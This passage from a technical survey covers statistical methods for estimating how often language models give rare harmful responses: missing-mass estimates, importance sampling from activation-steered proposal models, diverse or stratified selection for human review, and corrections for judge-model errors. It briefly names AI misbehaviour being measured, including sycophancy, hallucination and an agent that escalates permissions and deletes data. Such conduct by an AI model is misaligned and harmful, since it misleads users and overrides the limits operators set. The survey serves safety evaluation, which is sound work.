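The unseen 0.8% could consist of refusals in Portuguese, blank replies or phishing emails, and $f_1$ would be the same in each case. Harmful responses can also belong to clusters that have already appeared. If a model gave the same harmful answer 500 times, the estimated missing mass would be zero and the query risk would be close to 100%.

The missing mass is an upper bound on the query risk when the sample contains no harmful responses and no cluster mixes harmful responses with harmless ones, because all the harmful probability must then lie in unseen clusters. But a Good–Turing estimate of 0.8% for the missing mass is no improvement on the rule of three, which gives a limit of 0.6% for 500 responses without any clustering. If all 500 responses are identical refusals, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, while the rule of three still gives 0.6%.

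Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, keep querying a model for as long as another response substantially reduces the missing mass. They designed this stopping rule for finding correct answers to questions. On a prompt that the model nearly always refuses, the rule would probably end sampling after a few identical refusals, long before a rare harmful response had a reasonable chance of appearing.

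An evaluator can restrict the estimate to harmful clusters, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) does for any set of "interesting" items. The numerator becomes the number of harmful clusters seen exactly once, which is zero, and so not useful, until the first harmful response appears. If 10,000 responses include 12 harmful ones, and five of those are each the only one in its cluster, the estimated query risk is 0.12% and the estimated probability that the next response is a new kind of harmful response is 0.05%. Further sampling would be likely to find new kinds of harm.

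Every version of the estimate depends on the clustering. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* puts two responses in the same cluster if a classifier finds that each entails the other. A stricter rule that separated any two different texts would give an estimate of 100% for 500 refusals in 500 different wordings. A looser rule that grouped all replies on the same topic would give zero. Even if the classifier wrongly isolated only one refusal in 100, a sample of 500 would contain about five false singletons, enough to account for the whole 0.8%. With only four singletons, the evaluator can check for this by reading them.

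## Sampling from a shifted model and reweighting

Importance sampling draws responses from a proposal model and weights each one to correct for the difference between the proposal and the target, the model whose risk the evaluator wants to estimate. A good proposal can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but a poor one can give an estimate that looks precise and is far too low.

### Weighting each response

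Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the target's probability of a response and $q(y \mid x)$ for the proposal's. The query risk $p$ is the total of $\pi$ over all harmful responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q$ turns this total into an average over the proposal's responses:

$$p = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,h(y;x) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y;x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[w(y)\,h(y;x)\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

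The estimate from $N$ draws is therefore

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i)\,h(y_i;x).$$

Harmless responses add zero to the sum. A harmful response that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the target does has a weight of 1/1,000. Each term has an expected value of $p$, so the estimate is unbiased for any $N$.

Dividing by $q$ is valid only if the proposal gives positive probability to every harmful response that the target can give. Otherwise the estimate is too low on average, by the total probability that the target gives to the harmful responses the proposal excludes. Angell and colleagues require positive probability on all of the target's responses, which is more than the estimate needs. Top-p truncation of the proposal can break the condition unnoticed. The evaluator must also compute $\pi$ under the decoding settings whose risk is being estimated.

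The ideal proposal is

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,h(y;x)}{p}.$$

The ideal proposal distribution produces only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target model. Every weight then equals $p$, the target's probability of a harmful response, so one draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because computing its probabilities requires knowing $p$. A good proposal approximates it by producing harmful responses often and keeping their relative frequencies the same as under the target.

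### 500 samples at a risk of 1 in 10,000

Suppose the query risk is 0.0001 and the evaluator can draw only 500 samples. Plain sampling finds no harmful response 95% of the time. When it finds one, the estimate is 0.002, which is 20 times too high.

Now suppose a proposal gives harmful responses 30% of the time and makes each of them 3,000 times as likely as the target does. About 150 of the 500 responses are harmful, each with a weight of 1/3,000. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 0.0001. The estimate varies between runs only because the number of harmful responses does, so its relative error is 7%.

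Real proposals make some harmful responses more likely than others, so the weights differ. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into one part for the scarcity of harmful responses and another for the spread of their weights. If $p_q$ is the proposal's probability of a harmful response and $c$ is the standard deviation of the harmful responses' weights divided by their mean, the relative error is

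$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-p_q}{p_q} + \frac{c^2}{p_q}\right]}.$$

| Method, 500 samples | Relative error | Plain samples for the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 447% | 500 |
| Proposal, equal weights | 7% | 2.1 million |
| Proposal, $c = 3$ | 25% | 155,000 |
| Proposal, $c = 10$ | 82% | 15,000 |

A proposal that produces more harmful outputs can give a less accurate estimate. If a stronger shift raised the harmful share from 30% to 60% but doubled $c$ from 3 to 6, the error would rise from 25% to 35%.

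Evaluators often summarise the weights by the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the harmful responses' weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With 150 harmful responses, it is 150 if the weights are equal and about 15 if $c = 3$. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates this number to the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far apart the target and proposal distributions are. The paper also shows that this divergence determines a sample size sufficient for accuracy.

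### Building the proposal from the target

Angell and colleagues build the proposal from the target model itself. They use activation steering, which shifts a network's internal activations as it generates text, to steer the model towards the behaviour they want to measure. A higher strength setting produces more harmful responses but also makes the proposal less like the target, so the weights vary more. Two further settings bring the proposal back towards the target.

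The mixing setting $\alpha$ blends the two models' probabilities at each token:

$$q_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{steered}} + \alpha\,\pi.$$

The target's probability for a token is then at most $1/\alpha$ times the proposal's. The weight of a response is the product of these ratios over its tokens, so the weight of a $T$-token response is at most $\alpha^{-T}$, which is $10^{100}$ for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $T = 100$.

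In the switching setting, the steered model writes the first few tokens and the target writes the rest. Every ratio after the switch equals 1, so the weight depends only on the opening. Suppose all harmful responses share an opening that has probability 0.0002 under the target and 0.6 under the steered model, and half of the target's continuations from it are harmful. Then 30% of the proposal's responses are harmful, and each harmful response has a weight of 1/3,000, as in the equal-weight case. Switching helps less if harm can appear late in a response, after a harmless opening.

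Angell and colleagues choose the three settings by the cross-entropy method, which looks for the proposal with the smallest KL divergence from $q^*$. They can't draw from $q^*$, so they draw $k$ trial responses from a mixture of proposals with random settings, $q_{\text{rand}}$, and use importance sampling here as well. For each candidate setting $\phi$ they compute

$$-\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q_{\text{rand}}(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i;x)\,\log q_\phi(y_i \mid x)$$

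and keep the setting with the lowest value. That setting gives high probability to the harmful responses with the most weight. One batch of trial responses is enough to compare all the candidates, since each candidate only has to compute the probability of existing text.

Harmful responses that never appeared in the trial batch do not affect this choice. Angell and colleagues also tune on a subset of queries (10% in the test on harmful requests) and then use one setting for the whole dataset, although the best setting may differ between requests.

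### Comparison with 10,000 plain samples

For the 313 harmful requests and five models described earlier, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 responses per request from the proposal, using estimates from 10,000 plain samples as the reference. With the same number of draws, importance sampling came closer to the reference than plain sampling did, and most of its estimates were close to it. When they compared proposals of different steering strengths using 500 samples, the automatically chosen proposal had the lowest mean squared error for all five models.

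Other tests used harmless but leading questions to measure sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, and hallucination, which is making up facts. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. The tests used 20 questions for each trait and two target models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model scored each response for coherence and for the trait, and a response counted if it scored at least 50 out of 100 on both. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination in both models, as the error formula predicts.

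Angell and colleagues conclude that their estimates match the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples can estimate a risk on the order of 1 in 10,000. These two claims are hard to reconcile. If 500 samples were exactly as informative as 10,000 ordinary ones, the relative error at a risk of 0.0001 would be 100%, because 10,000 ordinary samples would contain only one harmful response on average. The method may well do better than that, but we can't confirm it by comparing the estimates with a reference that has the same 100% error.

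*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* later reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run, averaged five runs, and found less favourable results. The last column below gives the typical error that five plain sampling runs of the same size would have.

| Type of request | Reference risk | Harmful share under the proposal | Effective sample size | Error of the average estimate | Expected error, plain sampling |
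|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 5.9 | 31% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 4.7 | 44% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 1.0 | 129% | 28% |

The proposal in this rerun produced harmful responses about as rarely as the target, or more rarely, so the weights were uneven and the method brought almost no benefit. The paper promotes a rival method, and its team may have tuned this one badly. Harmful responses were also common enough for plain sampling to work. Still, the results show that the benefit depends on finding a good proposal for each request, and that the proposal's share of harmful responses is worth checking before anyone trusts the estimate.

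### Five in a trillion

Angell and colleagues left out every request for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful response, and they raised all estimates below 1 in a million to that value. The comparison therefore doesn't test the method where plain sampling fails.

The exclusion also distorts the comparison for the low-risk requests that remain. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 contains a harmful response about 10% of the time. When it does, the plain estimate averages about 1 in 10,000, so a perfect importance sampling estimate would look ten times too low. The exclusion would also hide an obvious error if importance sampling gave a risk of 1% for a request with no harmful responses among the plain samples.

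In a table on reworded requests, Angell and colleagues report a risk of 5 in a trillion that Phi-4 gives a harmful response to a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Plain sampling would need about 600 billion draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same question is zero, presumably because the sample from the proposal contained no harmful responses.

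The true risk for Phi-4 may be that small, but the same figure could result if the proposal generated harmful responses in a style Phi-4 almost never uses and missed those Phi-4 would generate. Yang and colleagues warn that proposals that reach a rare event through text unnatural for the target can miss the likelier ways of reaching it.

Importance sampling can work at very low probabilities. Yang and colleagues tested their own version on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 1 in a billion. They sampled from a copy of the target model with altered weights, trained to favour the event while staying close to the original. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in GPT-2 Small, 128 samples gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, which means that for a typical event, 95% of runs came within a factor of about 16 of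 the true value. Even counting the computation used for training, the procedure was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion that depend on particular tokens appearing. These results don't carry over directly to an estimate like the one for Phi-4, because harmful advice is much harder to define than the presence of a token, which a program can detect without error.

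### Long responses

Small differences between the proposal and the target multiply over the tokens of a response. Suppose the logarithm of the probability ratio varies independently at each token, with a standard deviation of 0.1 among the proposal's harmful responses, so that the two models typically differ by about 10% per token. If 30% of the proposal's responses are harmful, the relative error with 500 samples depends on response length as follows.

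| Tokens from the steered model | $c$ | Relative error | $e^L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 8% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 13% | 5.5 |
| 500 | 12 | 99% | 41 |
| 1,000 | 148 | 1,210% | 495 |

At 1,000 tokens, the error is larger than the 447% error of plain sampling at a risk of 0.0001. Switching to the target model after 20 tokens would bring the error back to 8% if 30% of the responses were still harmful.

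The last column comes from a different way of calculating the required sample size. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that accuracy requires roughly $e^L$ samples, where $L$ is the KL divergence from the proposal to the target's distribution over harmful responses:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(q^* \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q^*}\!\left[\log \frac{w(y)}{p}\right].$$

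For plain sampling, every weight is 1 and $e^L = 1/p$, or 10,000 at a risk of 0.0001. For the equal-weight proposal, $e^L = 1/0.3 \approx 3.3$. The sample must be larger than $e^L$ by a factor that grows with the spread of the log weights. At 1,000 tokens, that spread is about 3.2, so 500 samples would be only near the threshold. Most runs would give too low an estimate, and a few would give one that is far too high.

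Chatterjee and Diaconis prefer the average absolute error to the variance because making the variance small often takes many more samples than good performance requires. Rare, extreme weights dominate the variance even when most runs are accurate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the average absolute error can be moderate even when the variance is infinite.

An exact condition comes from Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. As the problem gets harder and the sample grows, the ratio of the estimate to the true risk approaches 1 if and only if

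$$\frac{w(Y)}{Np} \to 0,$$

where $Y$ is a harmful response drawn from the target. The fraction is the amount that one such response would add to the estimate, relative to the true risk. It is 0.7% for the equal-weight proposal with 500 samples and 2,000% for plain sampling. The test has to use the target's harmful responses, because the proposal may give others.

### Harm that the proposal almost never produces

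Suppose a request can lead to two kinds of harmful response. The target produces kind A with probability 0.00002 and kind B with probability 0.00008, so the query risk is again 0.0001. The proposal produces kind A 30% of the time, and all kind A responses have equal weights, but it produces kind B only once in 100,000 responses.

In 99.5% of runs with 500 samples, kind B doesn't appear. The estimate is then about 0.00002, five times too low, with an apparent relative error of 7%. In the other 0.5% of runs, one response of kind B appears with a weight of 8. It adds $8/500 = 0.016$ to the estimate, which makes it about 160 times too high. The estimate is correct on average:

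$$0.995 \times 0.00002 + 0.005 \times 0.016 \approx 0.0001.$$

Unbiasedness does little to help an evaluator who makes a single run. The evaluator would need about 300,000 draws from this proposal to have a 95% chance of seeing kind B, compared with 37,000 from the target.

Mixing in the target satisfies the support condition but doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the steered model never gives kind B, and the evaluator takes one whole response in eight from the target. Kind B then has probability $0.00008/8 = 0.00001$ under the proposal, as in the example. The mixture does cap every weight at 8, so the method needs at most about eight times as many samples as plain sampling.

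*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* measures this failure in its toxic-story experiments. The researchers set up Angell and colleagues' method for stories with a toxicity score above 5, then later used the same samples to count milder stories too.

| Lowest score counted as toxic | Reference, per million stories | Estimate, per million stories | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
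| 5 | 44 | 45 | 3% |
| 4.5 | 66 | 53 | 20% |
| 4 | 122 | 78 | 36% |
| 3 | 289 | 121 | 58% |

The ideal proposal for the strict definition gives milder stories no probability, so an evaluator who revises the definition of harm can't simply reuse its samples. If the judge misses some kind of harm while the evaluator is choosing the proposal, the proposal could have a similar gap.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the signal guiding a proposal towards the event should cover every important group of harmful responses. It may also favour some responses that turn out to be harmless, because these only waste samples. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, they suggest guiding the proposal towards deletion commands in general, including attempts that fail for lack of permission.

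### Diagnostics and their blind spots

In the example with kinds A and B, the usual diagnostics don't detect that kind B is absent from the sample. The sample contains about 150 harmful responses with equal weights, so the effective sample size is also about 150. Yang and colleagues say that the weights in a sample can't show whether harmful responses are missing from it.

The effective sample size can be far off, as one story prompt shows. In the rerun of Angell and colleagues' method, 45% of the proposal's stories for this prompt were toxic and the reported effective sample size was 747, which would suggest a relative error of about 4%. But over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the estimates averaged 1.67 in 100,000 with a spread of 3.72 in 100,000, and about 11% of runs gave zero. If that spread is a standard deviation, it is larger than the 2.9 in 100,000 that plain sampling would have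 had with the same number of draws.

The standard error computed from the weights has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis use 100 tosses of a fair coin as the proposal for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even at sizes where the actual error is large. They also prove that the estimated variance will probably fall below any given tolerance by a sample size that doesn't depend on how different the two distributions are. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, so the coin example is the better practical warning.

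They propose checking what share of the total weight comes from the largest single weight, averaged over repeated samples, and suggest 1% as a possible threshold. This check detected the problem with the coins, but they give a case where it fails. In that case, the proposal has a million equally likely outcomes. All but one have a weight of 0.5, and the last has a weight of about 500,000. A sample of 1,000 misses the last outcome 99.9% of the time. When it does, the largest share is 0.1%, and the estimated total probability is 0.5 instead of 1.

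A low effective sample size or one dominant weight is therefore good evidence of a bad estimate, but favourable values are only weak evidence of a good one. Comparing several proposals can reveal more. In the example, a proposal that produced kind B often and kind A almost never would usually give 0.00008, which disagrees with the estimate of 0.00002. The evaluator could then draw half the responses from each proposal and compute the weights as

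$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\tfrac{1}{2} q_1(y \mid x) + \tfrac{1}{2} q_2(y \mid x)}.$$

If each proposal produces its own kind of harm in 30% of draws, 500 draws in total estimate the full risk of 0.0001 with a relative error of about 8%.

Agreement between proposals is a useful check only if they are likely to miss different harmful responses. Proposals that apply the same steering at different strengths may well miss the same ones. A separately built proposal gives a stronger check, as does a large sample from the unshifted model, which doesn't depend on assumptions about what harmful responses look like.

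### Access to the model

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the target's weights, because steering changes activations inside the network. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies can't use it. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposals might need only the ability to start the model's response with chosen text and to read its token probabilities. The evaluator would still need probabilities for the full sampled response, or at least the part the proposal generated, because the importance weight can't be computed from text alone.

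Yang and colleagues point out that the method also needs examples of the behaviour to construct the push and choose the settings. Collecting these examples can itself be a rare-event problem. A developer with a library of known harmful responses can start from those, but a proposal built from them may miss kinds of harm the library lacks.

The published tests cover single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations, but have not tested them. For a reasoning model, the weight must include the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. A steered proposal that writes thousands of reasoning tokens would produce uneven weights, as happens with long responses. Switching early would help only if the opening of the reasoning largely determined whether the answer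 was harmful. For a conversation, the weight is the product of the weights of all the model's turns. The evaluator also has to simulate the user, so the estimated risk depends on how realistic that simulation is.

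## Which responses to judge, and how to correct the judge

A model can write 1,000 responses in minutes, but a person may have time to read only 20 of them. A random sample of 20 would probably miss a rare harmful response. A sample of 20 chosen for diversity is more likely to include a harmful response that looks unusual, but the harmful share of that sample is not the model's harm rate. An automatic judge can label all 1,000, but when harm is rare, its mistakes can outnumber the harmful responses. There are standard statistical corrections for both the selection bias and the judge's mistakes, but they work much less well when harm is rare.

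### Dividing by the chance of selection

In an invented pool of 1,000 responses to one prompt, 10 are outliers and 990 are similar refusals. A random procedure selects each outlier with probability 0.9 and each refusal with probability 1/90, which gives 9 outliers and 11 refusals on average. Suppose a person reads 20 responses selected this way and finds three harmful ones, all outliers. The harmful share of these responses is 15%, but this is a poor estimate of the share in the pool, because each outlier is 81 times as likely to be selected as each refusal.

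The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects for this by dividing each harmful response by its chance of selection. If $S$ is the selected set, $N$ the pool size, $h_i$ the harm label (1 or 0) and $\pi_i$ the chance of selecting response $i$, the estimated harmful share of the pool is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{h_i}{\pi_i}.$$

In the example, this is $(3/0.9)/1000 \approx 0.33\%$. Response $i$ adds $h_i/\pi_i$ to the sum with probability $\pi_i$, so it adds $h_i$ on average and the estimate is unbiased. This holds even when selecting one response changes the others' chances of being selected, as *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets* (2018) points out. If the pool came from a proposal model, each harmful response's term is also multiplied by its importance weight, giving $w(y_i)\,h_i/\pi_i$.

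As with importance sampling, every harmful response in the pool needs a positive chance of selection. Greedy PoolDPP fails this requirement because responses outside its chosen set cannot be selected. An evaluator who wants only to find harmful responses, not estimate how common they are, can still use it. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) separates these two goals and ranks prompts for further sampling without first estimating each one's failure probability.

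### Selection chances in a determinantal process

For an ordinary determinantal process, which favours sets of dissimilar items, the chance of selecting item $i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of

$$K = L(L + I)^{-1}.$$

For the three free-afternoon answers used earlier, this gives a chance of 0.37 for each baking answer and 0.49 for the novel. The chances are different for the k-DPP, which always returns $k$ items. With $k = 2$, they are 0.55 for each baking answer and, as given earlier, 0.91 for the novel.

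Barthelmé, Amblard and Tremblay (2018), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Fixed-size and Varying-size Determinantal Point Processes*, give the formula for the fixed-size version. Let $\lambda_j$ be the eigenvalues of $L$, $U_{ij}$ the $i$-th entry of the $j$-th unit eigenvector, and $e_k(\lambda)$ the sum of all products of $k$ different eigenvalues. Then

$$\pi_i = \sum_j U_{ij}^2 \, \frac{\lambda_j \, e_{k-1}(\lambda_{-j})}{e_k(\lambda)},$$

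where $\lambda_{-j}$ leaves out the $j$-th eigenvalue. The ordinary process has the same formula with $\lambda_j/(1+\lambda_j)$ in place of the fraction.

The exact fixed-size calculation can be numerically unstable, so Barthelmé and colleagues recommend an approximation in most cases. It is based on multiplying $L$ by a constant so that the ordinary process returns $k$ items on average, then using that process's selection chances. With only three answers, this simple version gives 0.81 for the novel instead of 0.91, but they prove that the two processes' selection chances converge as the collection grows.

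A determinantal process could produce the selection chances in the pool of 1,000. Suppose every embedding has squared length 9, each outlier's embedding is perpendicular to all the others, and the refusals consist of 11 wordings with mutually perpendicular embeddings and 90 copies each. An outlier then has a $9/10$ chance of being picked, and a refusal has a chance of $9/811$, or about 1/90, because the process almost always picks exactly one copy of each wording.

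### When a refusal turns out to be harmful

Suppose one of the 990 apparent refusals is harmful, perhaps because it apologises and then gives the instructions anyway. The procedure misses this response 89 times out of 90. When the procedure does select it, that one response adds $90/1000$, or 9 percentage points, to the estimate.

The next table compares this procedure with reading 20 responses chosen uniformly at random. It gives the standard error of the estimated harmful share in percentage points, assuming the diverse procedure selects each response independently.

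| Harmful responses in the pool | True share | Diverse selection | Uniform selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three outliers | 0.3% | 0.06 | 1.2 |
| Three outliers and one refusal | 0.4% | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Four refusals | 0.4% | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The diverse selection is as accurate as reading 900 uniformly chosen responses if all the harm is among the outliers, but worse than a uniform selection if all the harm is among the refusals. The method's stability therefore depends on how informative the embedding is about harm, and the earlier tests of encoders on maths solutions showed that embeddings can often miss relevant differences.

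The estimate of 0.33% also doesn't reflect this uncertainty. The person read only about 11 refusals and found them all harmless. By the zero-count formula, that result is consistent with up to 24% of the refusals being harmful, and reading more outliers can't lower that limit.

Dissimilarity can make the estimate more precise when the embedding groups harmful responses together. In a determinantal process, the chance of selecting both $i$ and $j$ is $\pi_i\pi_j - K_{ij}^2$, compared with $\pi_i\pi_j$ under independent selection. *Determinantal Sampling Designs* (2015) uses these joint chances to compute the exact variance of such estimates. Because harm labels are never negative, the variance can't exceed that of independent selection with the same individual chances. Suppose one of the 11 refusal wordings is harmful, which makes 9% of the pool harmful. Independent selection may pick none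 or several of its 90 copies, and the standard error is 9 percentage points. The determinantal process nearly always picks one, which reduces the standard error to 0.3 points.

The pool is also only a sample from the model, so judging every response in it perfectly would still leave sampling error. At a query risk of 0.3%, the harmful share of a pool of 1,000 has a standard error of 0.17 percentage points, nearly three times the selection error in the table's best case.

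### Stratified sampling

A simpler design is to sort the pool into groups, called strata, and read a random sample from each. The evaluator multiplies the harmful share of each sample by the size of its stratum, then adds the results to estimate the number of harmful responses in the pool. In the example, a person could read all 10 outliers and 10 of the 990 refusals. The estimate would equal the Horvitz–Thompson estimate with selection probabilities of 1 and 1/99. This design doesn't require eigenvalues, and the evaluator can sort by any signal that is easy to compute, including an automatic judge's score.

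The standard rule for dividing the labels is Neyman allocation, which gives stratum $h$ a number of labels proportional to $N_h \sigma_h$, where $N_h$ is its size and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of its harm labels. The allocation depends heavily on $\sigma_h$, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. If three outliers and no refusals are harmful, all the labels should go to the outliers. If one refusal is also harmful, 87% should go to the refusals, because there are so many of them.

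*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to choosing which benchmark questions to label. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the semantic entropy of its answers determines the question's stratum. The method estimates the unknown $\sigma_h$ from how often those answers agree. On multiple-choice benchmarks, it matched the precision of uniform sampling with 22.9% fewer labels on average. It adds a constant of 0.75 to the estimate of $\sigma_h$, which can't exceed 0.5, so no stratum receives labels at more than 1.7 times the rate of another. This protects against poor estimates but also limits the gain, and a search for rare harm would need far more uneven sampling.

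*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) sorts items into strata by a judge model's score and uses the scores to estimate where human labels will vary most. For one system, human labels didn't vary in the five lowest-scoring strata, so moving labels from there to other strata would have lost no precision. But an evaluator learns this only after collecting the labels. In a safety test, any harm that the judge can't recognise would also fall in the lowest-scoring strata.

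### Active testing

Active testing chooses items to label one at a time, with probabilities that depend on how badly the target model is predicted to do on each. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) make these predictions with a second model. They reweight each label by the inverse of its selection probability, adjusted for sampling without replacement. On text classification tasks, this typically reduced the error of the estimated loss by 25% to 50% compared with uniform sampling.

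The method failed on one dataset, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. When Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 reviews on which the target model had the highest loss, 75% had the wrong label. Removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. A safety evaluator can't safely remove surprising cases, because a response unexpectedly labelled harmful may really be harmful. It would be better to have a second person check any label that has a large effect on the estimate.

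Liu and colleagues found that two versions of this method, adapted to free-form answers, did no better than uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights. When the second model is confident about an item on which the target fails, that item is unlikely to be selected but has a large weight if it is, like the harmful response among the refusals. Stratified sampling limits this problem because every item in a stratum has the same chance of selection.

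### False alarms at low rates

So far the labels have been correct. Suppose instead that an automatic judge labels every response. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful responses it flags, is 90%, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses it flags, is 0.5%. If the query risk is 0.0001, then the judge flags

$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.005 \times 0.9999 \approx 0.0051$$

of all responses. The raw estimate is about 51 times too high, and only $0.00009/0.0051 \approx 1.8\%$ of the flags are correct.

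A false-positive rate of 0.5% is lower than most measured values. *SARSteer* (2025), on the safety of models that process audio, compares a judge model with human labels on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses (1.6%) and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (13.7%). All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related content, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tests 20 judge configurations on conversations with AI companions and reports false-positive rates from 3% to 90%, including 26% for GPT-5.4, 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate for plain refusals may be lower, but evaluators can't assume this.

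Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect human rights, one judge with no worked examples in its prompt missed 14 to 20 violations for every compliant response it wrongly flagged. An evaluator therefore has to measure both error rates for the specific judge being used, on the kind of response it will judge.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

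If the judge flags a share $g$ of the responses, has sensitivity $s$ and has false-positive rate $f$, then $g = sp + f(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true rate. Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening:

$$\hat p = \frac{g - f}{s - f}.$$

With the numbers above, it gives $(0.00509 - 0.005)/(0.9 - 0.005) = 0.0001$, as it should. But nearly all of the flagged share cancels in the subtraction, so a small mistake in $f$ causes a large error in the estimate. If the evaluator believes that $f$ is 0.4%, the estimate is 12 times too high, and at 0.6% it is negative.

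*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in all three quantities. The table applies the paper's variance formula to 10,000 judged responses, plus 1,000 responses that people labelled harmless and 100 that they labelled harmful.

| Quantity | Estimated from | Standard error it causes, relative to the true rate |
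|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1,000 harmless responses | 25 times |
| Share flagged | 10,000 judged responses | 8 times |
| Sensitivity | 100 harmful responses | 0.03 times |

Most of the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the judge's false-positive rate. To reduce that uncertainty to half the true rate of harm, people would have to label about 2.5 million harmless responses. Without a judge, they could reach the same precision by labelling 40,000 responses from the model. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone. For this judge, the rate of harm would have to be above about 0.7%.

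The correction works better for common outcomes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points. On 164 pairs labelled by people, GPT-5.4 identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. The exact 95% interval for that false-positive rate runs from 0.7% to 9%, so the rate is known far too imprecisely to measure an event with a probability of 0.0001. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses estimated judge error rates to test whether a model's failure rate exceeds a threshold, and its experiments cover thresholds from 1% to 99%.

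Reusing a judge's measured error rates for a new model is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared judges' performance on two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the difference $s - f$ was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. Estimates of rare harm are even more sensitive to changes in error rates. If $f$ is 0.5% for an old model and 0.6% for its successor, correcting both with the old value makes the successor look 12 times as risky as it is. The false flags in *SARSteer* suggest that $f$ could rise like this simply because the successor explains its refusals at greater length.

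### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects for the judge's errors without estimating $s$ and $f$. The judge labels a large sample, and people label a small random sample from the same source. The estimate is the share of the large sample that the judge flags, plus the average of the human label minus the judge label in the small sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size and has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples.

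Lee and colleagues point out that that advantage depends on how the human-labelled sample is drawn. PPI becomes biased if harm is more common in that sample than in the responses under test, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator does not, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Safety teams often collect extra harmful examples to study a judge, and they can't use the resulting sample for PPI without reweighting it.

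At a risk of 0.0001, PPI has the same weakness as the older correction. With 500 random human labels, its standard error is about 32 times the true rate, compared with 4.5 times for human labels alone, because a couple of false flags more or less in the small sample change the estimate greatly. PPI++ refines this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a factor $\lambda$ chosen to minimise the variance. For this judge, $\lambda$ is less than 0.02, so PPI++ barely uses the judge and reduces the variance by less than 2% compared with using human labels alone.

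### Rechecking the flags

The judge is much more useful for deciding which responses people should read. If a person rechecks every flag and removes the false ones, the false-positive rate no longer affects the estimate. The evaluator then divides the number of confirmed flags by the total number of responses and by the judge's sensitivity. The table shows how many human labels each method needs for a relative error of 50% at a risk of 0.0001, assuming that judge labels are free and people make no mistakes.

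| Method | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.5 million |
| PPI | 2.0 million |
| Human labels alone | 40,000 |
| PPI++ | 39,400 |
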